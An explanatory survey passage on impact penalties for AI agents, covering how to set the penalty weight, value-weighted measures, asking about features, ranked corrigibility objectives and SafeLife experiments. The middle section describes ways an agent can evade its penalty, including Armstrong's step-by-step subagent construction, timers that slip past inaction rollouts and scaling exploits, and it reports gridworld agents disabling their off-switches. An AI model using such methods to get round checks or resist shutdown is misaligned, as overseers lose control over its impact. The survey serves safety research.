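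The designer could instead set a limit directly and tell the agent to earn as much as it can within it. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ is then a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which the penalised problem and the limited problem have the same solution. For the dam with the quadratic penalty, a limit of 5 centimetres corresponds to λ = 1, and a limit of 1 centimetre to λ = 5.

A fixed penalty weight and a fixed limit give different results when circumstances change. If the electricity price doubles, an agent with λ fixed at 5 lowers the lake by 2 centimetres instead of 1. An agent with a limit of 1 centimetre still lowers it by 1, and the multiplier rises to 10. A limit suits designers who know how much change they can tolerate, and a fixed weight suits those who would accept more change for more reward.

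For some limits, no penalty weight has the same effect. With the absolute penalty, for example, no λ makes the agent stop at 5 centimetres. The multiplier for that limit is λ = 10, but at that weight the agent is indifferent to how much it releases.

On the third reading, given in Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's 2019 paper, λ loosely expresses how far the designer believes the specified reward may be wrong. Lindner and colleagues give this a Bayesian form, in which the penalty is like a prior belief that the agent should stay near the baseline and the task reward is like evidence for moving away from it. A larger λ means that the agent needs stronger evidence. A designer with more doubt about the reward would therefore choose a larger λ, but couldn't calculate its value from, say, a 10% chance that the reward omits something important.

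### Preparing for a corrected objective

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, do obtain a number for the penalty's weight, by describing the problem as a game between an agent and its designer. The agent knows only how probable each candidate objective is, and can learn nothing more until the designer reveals the true one at some random step. The agent pursues that objective from then on. A taxi driver between customers is in a similar position, and should wait within easy reach of many likely passengers.

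Suppose the designer reveals the objective with the same probability p at every step. The best policy before that moment is then the one that maximises the total of

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) × E[V(s′) − V(s)]

R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over the candidate objectives. V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s once it knew the objective, and V(s′) is the same quantity for the baseline state s′. E is the average over the candidates. The discount factor is (1 − p)γ instead of γ because the waiting period may end at any step. The formula has the form of an impact penalty with λ = p/(1 − p).

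To see where this weight comes from, suppose the agent expects the correction at step 11, so that p = 1/11 and λ = 0.1. A shortcut at the start would earn it one extra point on each of the following 10 steps, but would permanently lower what it can earn afterwards by L. Without discounting, the shortcut is worth taking if L is below 10. The formula gives the same result, since 1 is greater than 0.1 × L exactly when L is below 10.

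This λ depends on how soon the correction will come, while doubt about the objective enters through the probabilities of the candidate objectives. If the agent expects the correction at step 1,001, λ is only 0.001, however unsure the designer is, because the agent must act on its best guess until then. The game therefore supports the idea that a penalty hedges against a wrong objective, but not that λ alone measures how wrong the objective may be.

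It also does not justify the other parts of existing penalties. The baseline value V(s′) is the same whatever the agent does, so subtracting it doesn't affect behaviour, whichever baseline policy is used. The formula has no absolute value, so the agent earns a bonus for every gain in ability. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward is roughly a special case, and without a baseline it made the agent take the sushi. The researchers themselves warn that an agent seeking ability might stop people from correcting it. They say that choosing the baseline and the function f "remains more of an art than a science", and they have not derived any existing method as a solution to the game.

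They used the game to grade attainable utility preservation in two of the earlier gridworlds, the ones with the crate and the pacing person. They assumed that the true objective arrives at step 10, and scored each agent by adding what it had earned by then, judged by the true objective, to the most it could earn afterwards. The penalised agent had 20 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.01. The table gives its score minus that of an agent without a penalty.

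| True objective | Crate | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives, average difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random objectives, share with a positive difference | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The large differences in the third row are unsurprising, since researchers designed the method to pass these tests. Their size presumably reflects the scoring, because a side effect that subtracts 2 points at every later step subtracts 500 in total with γ = 0.996. The last row is more interesting because an agent that has left the crate alone can still shove it into the corner if the designer turns out to want that, so it loses very little by waiting. The random objectives give weaker support. In the room with the person, the penalty helped about half the time, and Turner and colleagues do not know why the two rooms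 differ.

An experiment in the appendix removes the absolute value from the penalty. Under the formula as printed, the agent then earns reward for losing abilities, yet it behaved exactly as before. Either the formula contains a misprint or these rooms are a weak test.

### Why the useful range can be narrow

In practice, designers usually start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does the task. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. Designers have little idea what the right value is, so they have little idea how fast to approach it. They might lower λ in a million small steps while the agent stays idle, then skip the safe range on the next step, and the agent would behave dangerously.

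Suppose an agent manages a plantation with a beetle outbreak. It can do nothing, treat the infested trees, or burn down the whole section. Treatment earns 10 points and causes 4 units of deviation. Burning gets rid of more beetles and earns 29 points, but causes 12 units of deviation.

| λ | Do nothing | Treat | Burn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −7 | do nothing |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | treat |
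| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | burn |

A designer who lowers λ one unit at a time sees an idle agent at 3 and a fire at 2. The agent treats the trees only if λ is between 2.375 and 2.5. In general, with u for the task reward and d for the deviation of each plan, the agent chooses the moderate plan only if

(u_burn − u_treat) / (d_burn − d_treat) < λ < u_treat / d_treat

The left side is the extra reward that going further brings per unit of extra deviation, and the right side is the reward that acting moderately brings per unit of deviation. The range is wide if the first units of deviation bring most of the reward. If drastic action brings more reward per unit of deviation than moderate action, the range is empty.

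The range can also disappear later. If the agent finds a slightly better way to burn trees, worth 31 points, the lower end rises to 2.625, which is above the upper end. An agent whose designer had chosen 2.4 would then burn the section. Naiff and Goel warn that the safe and effective range may be unstable in this way.

Smaller steps help only if they are smaller than the safe range, whose width the designer does not know. Lindner and colleagues think other common ways of tuning such settings have the same problem. A designer who lowers λ too far can raise it again, but only where the mistake did no harm, as in a simulator. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. For example, designers could run a trading system on historical prices and then on deliberately extreme ones. Such testing depends on people recognising a bad outcome,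 and Naiff and Goel are unsure how well anyone can tell that λ has left the safe range.

In the plantation, a limit on deviation would be much easier to tune than a penalty weight. Any limit from 4 units up to just under 12 makes the agent treat the trees, even when burning is worth 31 points. A designer who raised the limit from zero one unit at a time would reach a working value at 4. However, the limit has to hold in every run, because if it applied only to the average, a limit of 5 units would mean the agent could burn the section one time in eight and treat the trees otherwise.

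Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that a safe λ may not exist. News that a powerful AI had done something could by itself affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the measure registers such effects, the designer can only choose between an idle agent and a dangerous one, as with chaotic effects on the weather. *Low impact* also describes a still worse case, in which every option already has the largest possible penalty, so λ does not affect the agent's choice. This happened with unreachability in the Sushi room.

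### When the measure ignores value

Careful tuning also cannot correct a penalty based on the wrong measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for the amount it produces, and it can choose between reactions with different waste products. To protect the environment, the designers penalize the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that is not running, so a tonne of oxygen incurs the same penalty as a tonne of poison.

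Suppose the plant has two reactions that make equal amounts of product.

| Reaction | Task reward | Waste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 tonnes, toxic | 100 − 2λ |
| B | 100 | 10 tonnes, oxygen | 100 − 10λ |

Reaction A, which produces poison, has a higher total than the harmless reaction for every λ above zero. Once λ exceeds 50, even A's total is negative and the plant stands idle, so no weight gives the harmless reaction.

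Raising λ can even make the outcome worse. If reaction B earned 110 instead, the agent would choose it for any λ below 1.25 and switch to the toxic reaction above that. A designer who raised λ above 1.25 as a precaution would cause the release that the penalty was meant to prevent.

The penalty also deters improvements because it treats good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues add that the plant's agent might discover how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. People would want it to do so, but the removal earns no task reward and moves the atmosphere away from the baseline, so a penalty on all change discourages it at every λ above zero.

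Lindner and colleagues concede that very good surprises may be rare. But the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves is weakest for problems they have not managed to solve. For example, people did not choose the present level of carbon dioxide because they liked it, but an agent that protects the present state will also protect that level.

### Rewarding or exempting the wanted change

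The simplest fix is to add a reward for the desired change to the task. If removing a tonne of carbon dioxide counts as one unit of deviation, a reward above λ per tonne outweighs the penalty. However, this only works for benefits the designer anticipated, and it raises the same difficulties that Lindner and colleagues described for the rescued vase.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose leaving the wanted effect out of the penalty. They argue that designers can describe the good they want from an AI much better than all the harm they fear. In their simplest version, the AI sends a message O, and a device that produces random messages takes its place if the AI is off. The penalty compares the world where the AI sent O with the world where the device happened to send the same O:

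R = max over cells v of |P(v | on, O) − P(v | off, O)|

The effects of the message now appear on both sides and cancel out. The penalty still applies if the AI influences the world in any other way, such as by escaping from its computer. But nothing restricts the message itself, and a persuasive or deceptive one could do great harm.

A stricter version exempts a result instead of a message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether the stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announced success. Without the AI, they would succeed one time in a thousand, which is unusual but not strange, so the AI's world should look like one in which the owners were lucky. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes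 likely a result that could have happened anyway. The method therefore can't deliver anything that has almost no chance of happening without the AI, and it needs a result that people can recognise and announce.

Their third method splits a large task between two AIs. To aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each is penalised only for the impact it would have if the other were off. The laser would then miss, so supplying the correct coordinate would change very little, and each AI supplies it. Because both are in fact on, the laser hits the asteroid. This works only while neither AI can observe the other. If two robots built this way met, each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on, and Armstrong and Levinstein consider their behaviour undefined. They report no experiments for any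 of the three methods.

### Weighting the deviation by value

Designers could keep the penalty general but make its measure of impact reflect how good or bad each change is. In the chemical plant, they could count a tonne of toxic waste as 50 units and a tonne of oxygen as zero. Reaction A would then score 100 − 100λ and reaction B would score 100, so the agent would choose B for any λ above zero. If designers assigned a negative number to removing carbon dioxide, the penalty for removing it would become a bonus.

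Lindner and colleagues note that designers can already express such judgements in attainable utility preservation by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what they care about. One goal could reward clean water in the river. The absolute difference would still discourage the agent from making the water cleaner, so the designer would also need a function f that distinguishes gains from losses.

However, these values have to be roughly right in every state the agent might reach, and mistakes in them have the same effect as mistakes in the reward. Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify value an open question. Naiff and Goel suggest a less demanding rule, which would stop the agent only from taking high-impact actions whose value is low or very uncertain. The agent would then not need to value low-impact actions. It could remove the carbon dioxide if it had good reason to think this valuable,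 but the rule still relies on the agent's value estimates when the stakes are highest.

### Asking which features may change

People can supply the missing judgements when the agent needs them. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of an environment into free features, which the agent may change, locked features, which it must not change, and features whose status is unknown. The agent treats the unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise. Their method has no λ, because no amount of task reward can justify changing a locked feature.

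In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The other routes all require opening an inner door, and two of them also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot hasn't been told whether its user would mind any of this. Asking about every object in the building would be tedious, so the program identifies which questions matter.

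The algorithm first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, and the best plan crosses the carpet. It then locks the carpet and plans again, and the new best plan involves the inner door and one of the boxes. It repeats this with different combinations locked until no new features appear. The carpet, the inner door and two boxes are relevant. A third box and another door are not, because no best plan would ever change them. Four relevant features have sixteen combinations, and a shortcut lets the algorithm skip eleven of them. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature doubles the work.

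If the robot may ask only once, about a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose its known safe route takes 20 steps, permission to dirty the carpet would open a 6-step route, and permission to move a box would open a 10-step one. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that it may not dirty the carpet but could have moved the box, so it takes 10 more steps than if it had asked about the box. If it asks about the box, the worst case is the reverse, and it takes 14 extra steps. It therefore asks about the carpet. In simulated navigation tasks, the algorithm was faster than a more exhaustive search and found better questions than the best known rule of thumb. In a 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers look for a way to ask as few questions as possible before the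 agent either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

The method needs a complete model of how actions change the environment, a list of features, and a user who can accept or reject each one outright. It also assumes that the user's answer about one feature gives no information about another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real permissions are often conditional. A user might allow the inner door to be open only while the outer door is shut, so that the cat can't escape.

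Such questions would solve the toxic waste problem if the list of features distinguishes one kind of waste from another, but they would not solve the carbon dioxide problem. A feature is relevant only if the agent's best plan would change it if the agent were allowed to. Removing carbon dioxide earns no task reward, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should treat a high penalty as a sign to consult its designer, but this has the same limitation. It helps when the penalty stands in the way of the task, but an agent will not propose an improvement from which it gains nothing.

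### Inferring preferences and counting other agents

Shah and colleagues infer people's preferences from the state of the environment instead of asking them questions, as they did with the toy train. Clean water beside a factory could similarly be evidence that the people there have taken care not to release poison.

The inference works only where the state reflects what people wanted. The level of carbon dioxide in the air is also a result of human activity, but an unwanted one. An algorithm that treated this level as a preference might leave it alone or even add to it. To avoid this, the algorithm would need an accurate model of what people could change and how much effort or money each change would have taken. The present state also contains little evidence about options that nobody has had, such as removing carbon dioxide without effort or expense.

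Another approach, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, counts the agent's effects on other agents. If the agent repaired the broken lift, such a measure would count the residents' restored access to their flats as well as the agent's own access to the upper floors. It could also distinguish the two reactions in the chemical plant, since poison harms the neighbours and oxygen does not.

Such a measure requires a model of who the agent affects, what they want and what they can do. It doesn't protect anyone missing from the model, and designers have to decide whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. It also makes the agent's objective depend on what people want, which becomes a problem if the agent can change their preferences.

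### Ranking objectives instead of weighing them

With a single λ, a large enough reward can outweigh any side effect. Designers can prevent this by ranking the objectives, so that the agent uses a lower-ranked objective only to choose among the options that the higher-ranked ones leave open.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks low impact above task reward in an agent designed to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The agent's priorities, in order, are to wait for a person's approval before acting, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and earn task reward. The low-impact term adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't observe the whole state. It averages how much the agent's action changes the expected values of several auxiliary functions of the state, each ranging from 0 to 1.

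Although the design ranks the objectives, the agent still maximises a weighted sum, with weights from α₁ for waiting down to α₅ for the task. The ratio α₄/α₅ plays the part of λ. If the task utility lies between −B and B, it can vary by at most 2B. Low impact therefore always comes first if even the smallest non-zero impact, c, costs more than that:

λ > 2B/c

With B = 1 and c = 0.01, λ must be above 200. If impacts can be arbitrarily small, no finite λ is enough. The ranking is therefore an ordinary impact penalty with a bounded task reward and a very high weight, and it has the usual drawback of preventing desirable changes. In Nayebi's theorem for longer runs, every non-zero impact counts as a failure, even if a person has approved the action. An agent with this ranking could not break eggs for an omelette, whatever the reward, if any auxiliary function depended on the eggs. The impact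 term also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. If the world changes by itself, as the lake does in the rain, the term would count that change as deviation and give the agent a reason to interfere.

The design does tolerate some error. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning, and that wider gaps between the weights reduce it. The theorem for many decisions also requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus Bα₅. The margin for low impact is smaller than α₄, while M is larger than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Raising all the weights doesn't help, because M rises with them. The agents in the gridworld experiments on attainable utility had γ = 0.996, so the guarantee as printed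 does not cover an agent that plans as far ahead as they did. Nayebi leaves setting the gaps automatically, especially for γ close to 1, to future work.

The opposite ranking puts the task first. Lindner and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein in which the agent learns a separate penalty for negative side effects and minimises it while staying close to the best policy for the task. Suppose a robot's quickest route takes 100 steps and the designer allows 5 more. The robot will make a two-step detour around a vase but not a thirty-step one. In the chemical plant, the agent would choose the harmless reaction if that reduced production slightly, but the toxic one if the harmless reaction reduced production a lot. This ranking is therefore unsuitable where a side effect could be catastrophic. It is easier to tune, though, because a designer who knows the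 task can better judge how much task performance to give up than how heavily to penalise each unit of deviation.

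## Ways to satisfy the penalty without limiting impact

Even a well-chosen λ penalizes only the measured deviation. If an agent can keep that deviation small while its real effect on the world is large, a higher λ only strengthens its incentive to do so. The agent might move its effects to a variable that the measure leaves out, or alter the counterfactual before the comparison. It might also build a second agent whose actions the penalty doesn't count.

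### A variable outside the measure

The dam agent with a pump protected the lake by draining a nearby stream, which the penalty did not cover. A penalty can push an agent toward harming anything its measure omits. Suppose a robot can remove a stain by moving the furniture and scrubbing, or by spraying a solvent that gives off poisonous gas, and both methods earn the same reward. If the measure covers the furniture but not the air, the robot chooses the solvent whenever λ is above zero.

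An impact measure that includes everything may be swamped by details nobody cares about. This was Krakovna's main concern in a 2019 LessWrong discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Random auxiliary goals, for example, would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Limiting the agent's perception to what people can perceive would remove such details, but people can't always perceive poisonous gas, and the agent would incur no penalty for releasing gas it couldn't perceive.

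A penalty may also ignore effects that are too chaotic to predict. An agent with better foresight than its designers then has a reason to use those effects. For example, it might swing an election by serving apricots to someone who wants biscuits. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested rewarding agents for behaviour that people can understand, which could discourage this because serving the apricots has no ordinary explanation. She did not know whether this would work.

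### A counterfactual that the agent has altered

The stepwise baseline includes the effects of everything the agent did before its last action, and inaction rollouts correct this only for delayed effects that occur before the rollout ends. Suppose a program compares the variables exactly 20 steps ahead, and the agent starts a machine with a 21-step timer. The machine has not yet done anything when the rollout ends. One step later, the baseline also includes the running timer, so the agent is never penalized for what the machine does.

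Discounting avoids the sharp cut-off but still lowers the penalty for later effects, so the agent can reduce its penalty by postponing a side effect. If the effect itself earns the reward, postponing it shrinks the reward too.

An agent can also exploit how the penalty is scaled. Turner and colleagues' 2019 formula divides the change in auxiliary value by the value available to an idle agent. If that value is 10, an action that raises it by 5 incurs a penalty of 0.5λ. If the agent has already raised it to 100, the penalty for the same gain is only 0.05λ. The agent can also lower its total penalty by raising the value gradually. Going from 10 to 100 in one jump incurs a penalty of 9λ, but in many tiny steps the total is close to λ ln 10, or about 2.3λ.

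Designers can close some of these loopholes by making the agent count past penalties. In a 2018 example from Turner, pressing a button incurs a penalty of 0.1 and may bring a utility of 0.5, so no plan would include more than five presses. But an agent that makes a new plan at every step, and counts only future penalties, could keep pressing forever if no press ever brought the utility. Turner fixed this by subtracting past penalties from every later plan that involves any action, so that stopping eventually scores higher than pressing again.

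### A second agent

In early 2020 Armstrong argued that an agent could escape a penalty on its own abilities by building another agent, which he called a subagent. In his example, a gridworld, robot A earns 1 when any robot first steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to step on a red button, also worth 1. Both rewards shrink by a factor γ for each step needed to reach them. A starts eight steps from the red button, so its auxiliary value is γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ = 0.9. The parts of a second robot lie beside A.

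With the stepwise inaction baseline, A can proceed as follows:

1. It assembles the second robot without legs. A is still eight steps from the red button, just as if it had idled, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the robot with a conditional rule. If A heads for the red button, the robot helps or hinders it just enough that A's auxiliary value stays the same. If A does anything else, the robot is free to pursue the blue button by any means.
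3. It attaches the legs and switches the robot on. The measure asks how well A could do if it pursued the red button from now on. Because of the rule, the answer is still 0.43, and there is still no penalty.
4. It does nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline compares this with doing nothing, so the deviation is zero whatever the second robot does.

The measure evaluates A as if A will pursue the auxiliary goal, but A never does. The second robot therefore never has to keep its promise.

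With the inaction baseline, the baseline auxiliary value stays at 0.43. If the penalty counts only gains above that value, a high λ keeps A out of the short corridor to the blue button, because it passes close to the red button and would raise A's auxiliary value. A instead takes a winding corridor of 28 steps and earns 0.9²⁸, or 0.05. If A can build the second robot in five steps, that robot can take the short corridor in nine more, so the blue button is pressed after 14 steps and A earns 0.9¹⁴, or 0.23. The deviation is zero because A has stayed where it was and its auxiliary value is still 0.43.

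This works only if A gives up control of the second robot. If A could order it onto the red button as it walked past, A's auxiliary value would rise and the penalty would apply. The second robot also can't be heading for the red button, because A could then collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The workaround turns a restriction on being able to press the button into a weaker restriction on actually pressing it.

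A penalty on losses is harder to escape. In another of Armstrong's rooms, the red button is 15 steps away and there is only one pair of legs. If A gives its legs to an independent robot, its auxiliary value drops from 0.21 to 0 and A incurs the penalty. A can avoid the penalty only if the robot would obey an order to press the red button, so A must keep the ability to get the button pressed, which is what the penalty protects.

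If the penalty counts both gains and losses, the second robot has to be obedient but slow, so that A could still get the red button pressed in exactly eight steps. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but also a bank card.

### Which baselines and measures it affects

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* summarises when a subagent neutralises the penalty:

| What the measure counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
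|---|---|---|
| Changes in variables of the world | yes | no |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities, as in relative reachability | yes | no |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities, which attainable utility also counts | yes | mostly |

Adding inaction rollouts to the stepwise baseline brings its results closer to those in the right-hand column. The rollouts assume that A idles, which it does, so the second robot can't behave differently in the rollouts than in reality. In Armstrong's rooms, the starting-state baseline would give the same results as the inaction baseline because nothing there moves by itself.

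Armstrong concludes that the argument is a bigger problem for attainable utility than for relative reachability. Relative reachability was meant to preserve options, and it still does under the inaction baseline. Attainable utility was also meant to stop the agent from gaining power, but a subagent lets it gain more power than the penalty should allow.

With many auxiliary goals, the subagent has to hold many values steady at once. Armstrong doubts that this would stop the first agent from using it to escape the penalty. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, he notes that the subagent has many ways to keep the first agent's expected rewards constant. The subagent also doesn't have to bring the penalty to zero. Useful work would probably incur some penalty anyway, so the subagent is worth building if it lowers the total.

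A second agent isn't necessary either. If A could stop itself from turning while it walks, it could go straight past the red button without ever becoming more able to press it. The underlying weakness is that an agent can change its measured capability by restricting its own future actions.

### Proposed repairs

One repair is to include the second robot's abilities in the penalty, but the program would first have to recognise that robot as an agent. Armstrong points out that A could instead roll a boulder at the blue button. There is no clear sense in which the boulder "could" turn towards the red button, and a robot with a fixed program is hardly different. A broader penalty could count what anyone in the environment is able to do, but that would include people and give the agent a reason to stop them from improving their abilities.

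Turner proposed a different repair in 2020, which was to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. He reasoned that agents gain power in order to do better at their own goals, and that an agent can't become better at its task without the measure registering it. His final version was

penalty = λ × max(E[V(after acting)] − E[V(after idling)], 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, no-op))

V is the most task reward the agent could still collect, and Q(now, no-op) is the most it could still collect if it first does nothing for one step. The new denominator keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent grows stronger. In the off-switch room, the earlier learning agent disabled the switch for any λ up to 1, while the new agent disabled it only for λ up to 0.125.

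This version also has a loophole, which the LessWrong contributor Ofer noticed first. A can program the subagent to hold A back for one turn if A finishes building it on time, and to start on the task immediately if A finishes building it a turn late. Building and idling then leave A with the same expected reward at every step, so the penalty is always zero. Turner thought further changes to the design might solve this, but acknowledged that none of his other improvements had fixed it.

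Krakovna objected that the repair sets the penalty directly against the task, so she expected the agent either to do nothing or to ignore the penalty, depending on λ. She also gave the example of an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The AI would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, as long as it could go on designing viruses.

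Rohin Shah doubted that anyone could say what it means to pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine or switch to steel that reduces defects. Turner later agreed that his equations did not work as well as he had hoped.

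In Armstrong's analysis, an inaction baseline combined with a penalty only on losses withstands the subagent argument. But in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with that combination disabled their off-switch, because staying on counts as a gain and gains aren't penalized. So no tested combination both limits the agent's power and withstands the subagent argument.

These arguments are about ideal agents in gridworlds described on paper. Krakovna believed in 2020 that Armstrong was programming his gridworlds, but no published experiment appears to show a trained agent escaping a penalty this way. The agent would have to be able to build and program another agent, so the argument has little bearing on weak systems.

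### Whether impact measures help with alignment

Turner had started the 2019 LessWrong discussion after Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for his work, wrote that impact measures were unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. Some commenters questioned whether a good measure is possible. Shah thought it hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. Krakovna agreed about the trade-off but was willing to give up independence from human values. She argued that a measure only has to be easier to design than a full account of those values, and thought Shah and colleagues' method of inferring preferences from the state of a room might already meet that standard.

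Wei Dai expected impact measures to work in toy models but fail in the real world, where what counts as a bad side effect is too complex to specify. He read attainable utility preservation as aiming only to prevent catastrophes. An AI that was safe only in that sense could still do lesser harm, so people could not use it for ordinary purposes such as inventing a better widget.

Other objections would apply even to a perfect measure. Turner's own list, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, includes competition between developers. A penalty takes extra computation and training time, especially if designers tune λ cautiously, so developers under pressure have a reason to skip it. If many groups can build powerful AI and none can align it, the first to drop the penalty could cause the harm the others were trying to prevent. The same objection applies to any safeguard that requires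 extra computation or time.

In an objection that Turner quotes, Paul Christiano says he thinks things are more likely to go wrong gradually, as AI speeds up change until people no longer understand or steer it. People would want AI to help them manage that situation, and this help would itself have a large impact. A penalty on the size of change would apply to the help as well as to the changes it was meant to manage.

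Barnett collected arguments that impact penalties could still be useful. A penalty could act as a regulariser, a term that keeps a system from relying too heavily on limited evidence. An AI still learning what people value might begin with laundry and dishes, then take on larger projects as the evidence grew and the penalty shrank. A penalty could also limit what a system does during training, before anyone knows whether it is safe, or restrict early systems built for a single task, such as answering questions. Barnett was less hopeful about single-task systems, which he thought might lose out to rivals that had no penalty. These uses are less demanding than permanent control of a very capable AI, and the first two need a penalty only for a time.

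His last argument is that the research clarifies what impact is, whether or not anyone uses a penalty. Turner found this the most convincing. He wrote in 2020 that he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, but that the work had helped him define power and explain why agents with many different goals would seek it. In 2021 Krakovna also said that clearer concepts, such as interference, were a major contribution of the field. She still expected the best possible measure to involve the agent's available options in some way, though she was unsure that a good baseline exists. She worried most that designers would rely on a penalty that seems to work and leave out better safeguards.

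Turner's 2022 thesis presents limited impact as a goal to pursue while nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent. Soon afterwards, in looking back on his doctorate, he called attainable utility preservation "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. Krakovna replied that she too found impact measures of little use for alignment, apart from the conceptual clarity, and had stopped working on them.

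Nayebi's ranked design still uses the method as one of several safeguards, but does not rely on the penalty alone to stop an agent from gaining power.

Turner became slightly more positive in 2024. He found the old vase example quaint, because a robot run by a language model would probably understand that its owner wants the vase intact, and if it broke the vase, it would more likely do so by accident. But he thought attainable utility preservation might one day help train such agents to check with people before taking a high-impact action, though he added that simply asking them to check might be enough.

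## Computing the penalty in large environments and in language models

To train a language-model agent with attainable utility preservation, as Turner imagined in 2024, researchers would need a way to compute the penalty outside small gridworlds. In the gridworlds, they could simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing and store a value for every state, but they cannot do either in most environments that matter.

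### What the exact measures require

Relative reachability compares how easily an agent can get from each state to every other. A room with 50 states has 2,500 pairs of states, which a program can store in a table, but an environment with a billion states has 10¹⁸ pairs. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) give this quadratic growth as the reason the method has difficulty scaling, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Even a board of 26 by 26 squares, each either full or empty, has far more than a billion states, at about 10²⁰³.

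Attainable utility needs fewer values, one for each action in each state for each auxiliary goal. But in the 2019 gridworlds, the program gave every state its own random reward. If rewards are assigned this way in a large environment, where an agent may never see the same state twice, the agent can't use the rewards it has already collected to predict the next one.

The inaction baselines are a problem too, since nobody can run a copy of a real kitchen with an idle robot in it.

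### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three live neighbours. These rules produce stable shapes, shapes that oscillate, and long chaotic sequences.

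SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. In creation levels, it earns 3 points for each live cell it places on a blue square. In removal levels, it earns 1 point for each red cell it clears. It then leaves through an exit. The board also has green patterns, often right beside the agent's work, that don't affect its reward. Many are fragile, so one careless step can make one collapse. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

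The side-effect score compares the board the agent leaves behind with the board as it would have been without the agent. A single moment can be misleading when patterns move, so the program runs both boards for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds each type of cell. It then computes the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one board's distribution of cells into the other's. Moving a cell by x squares adds tanh(x/5) to the distance, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. A cell that appears or disappears adds 1. On a board without randomness, an agent that disturbs nothing scores exactly 0.

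Wainwright and Eckersley intended this score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells, which a designer could have asked for directly, and the test would no longer show whether a general penalty works.

### The 2019 penalty experiments

Training used a much cruder penalty with a starting-state baseline, which needs no simulator. An agent loses λ whenever a cell changes from its starting value and gets λ back if it restores the cell. Cells containing goals or the agent don't count. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that improves a neural network's policy in small steps, and λ rose gradually to its final value during training.

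The table gives results for levels without spawners. Task performance and damage to green patterns are both fractions of the maximum possible.

| λ | Creation: task | Creation: damage | Removal: task | Removal: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

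Wainwright and Eckersley considered λ = 1 a good compromise, though they called the agents' safety quite poor. At higher values, some of the reduction in damage came from agents that had stopped working. With λ = 1.5, the average creation episode lasted 980 steps, and the program ended episodes at 1,000 steps on the assumption that the agent was stuck. Results also varied widely between levels, and the table reports only one trained agent per setting, so small differences mean little.

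Spawners made the penalty harmful. These are the results for removal levels that contained them:

| λ | Task | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 988 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 998 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1,001 |

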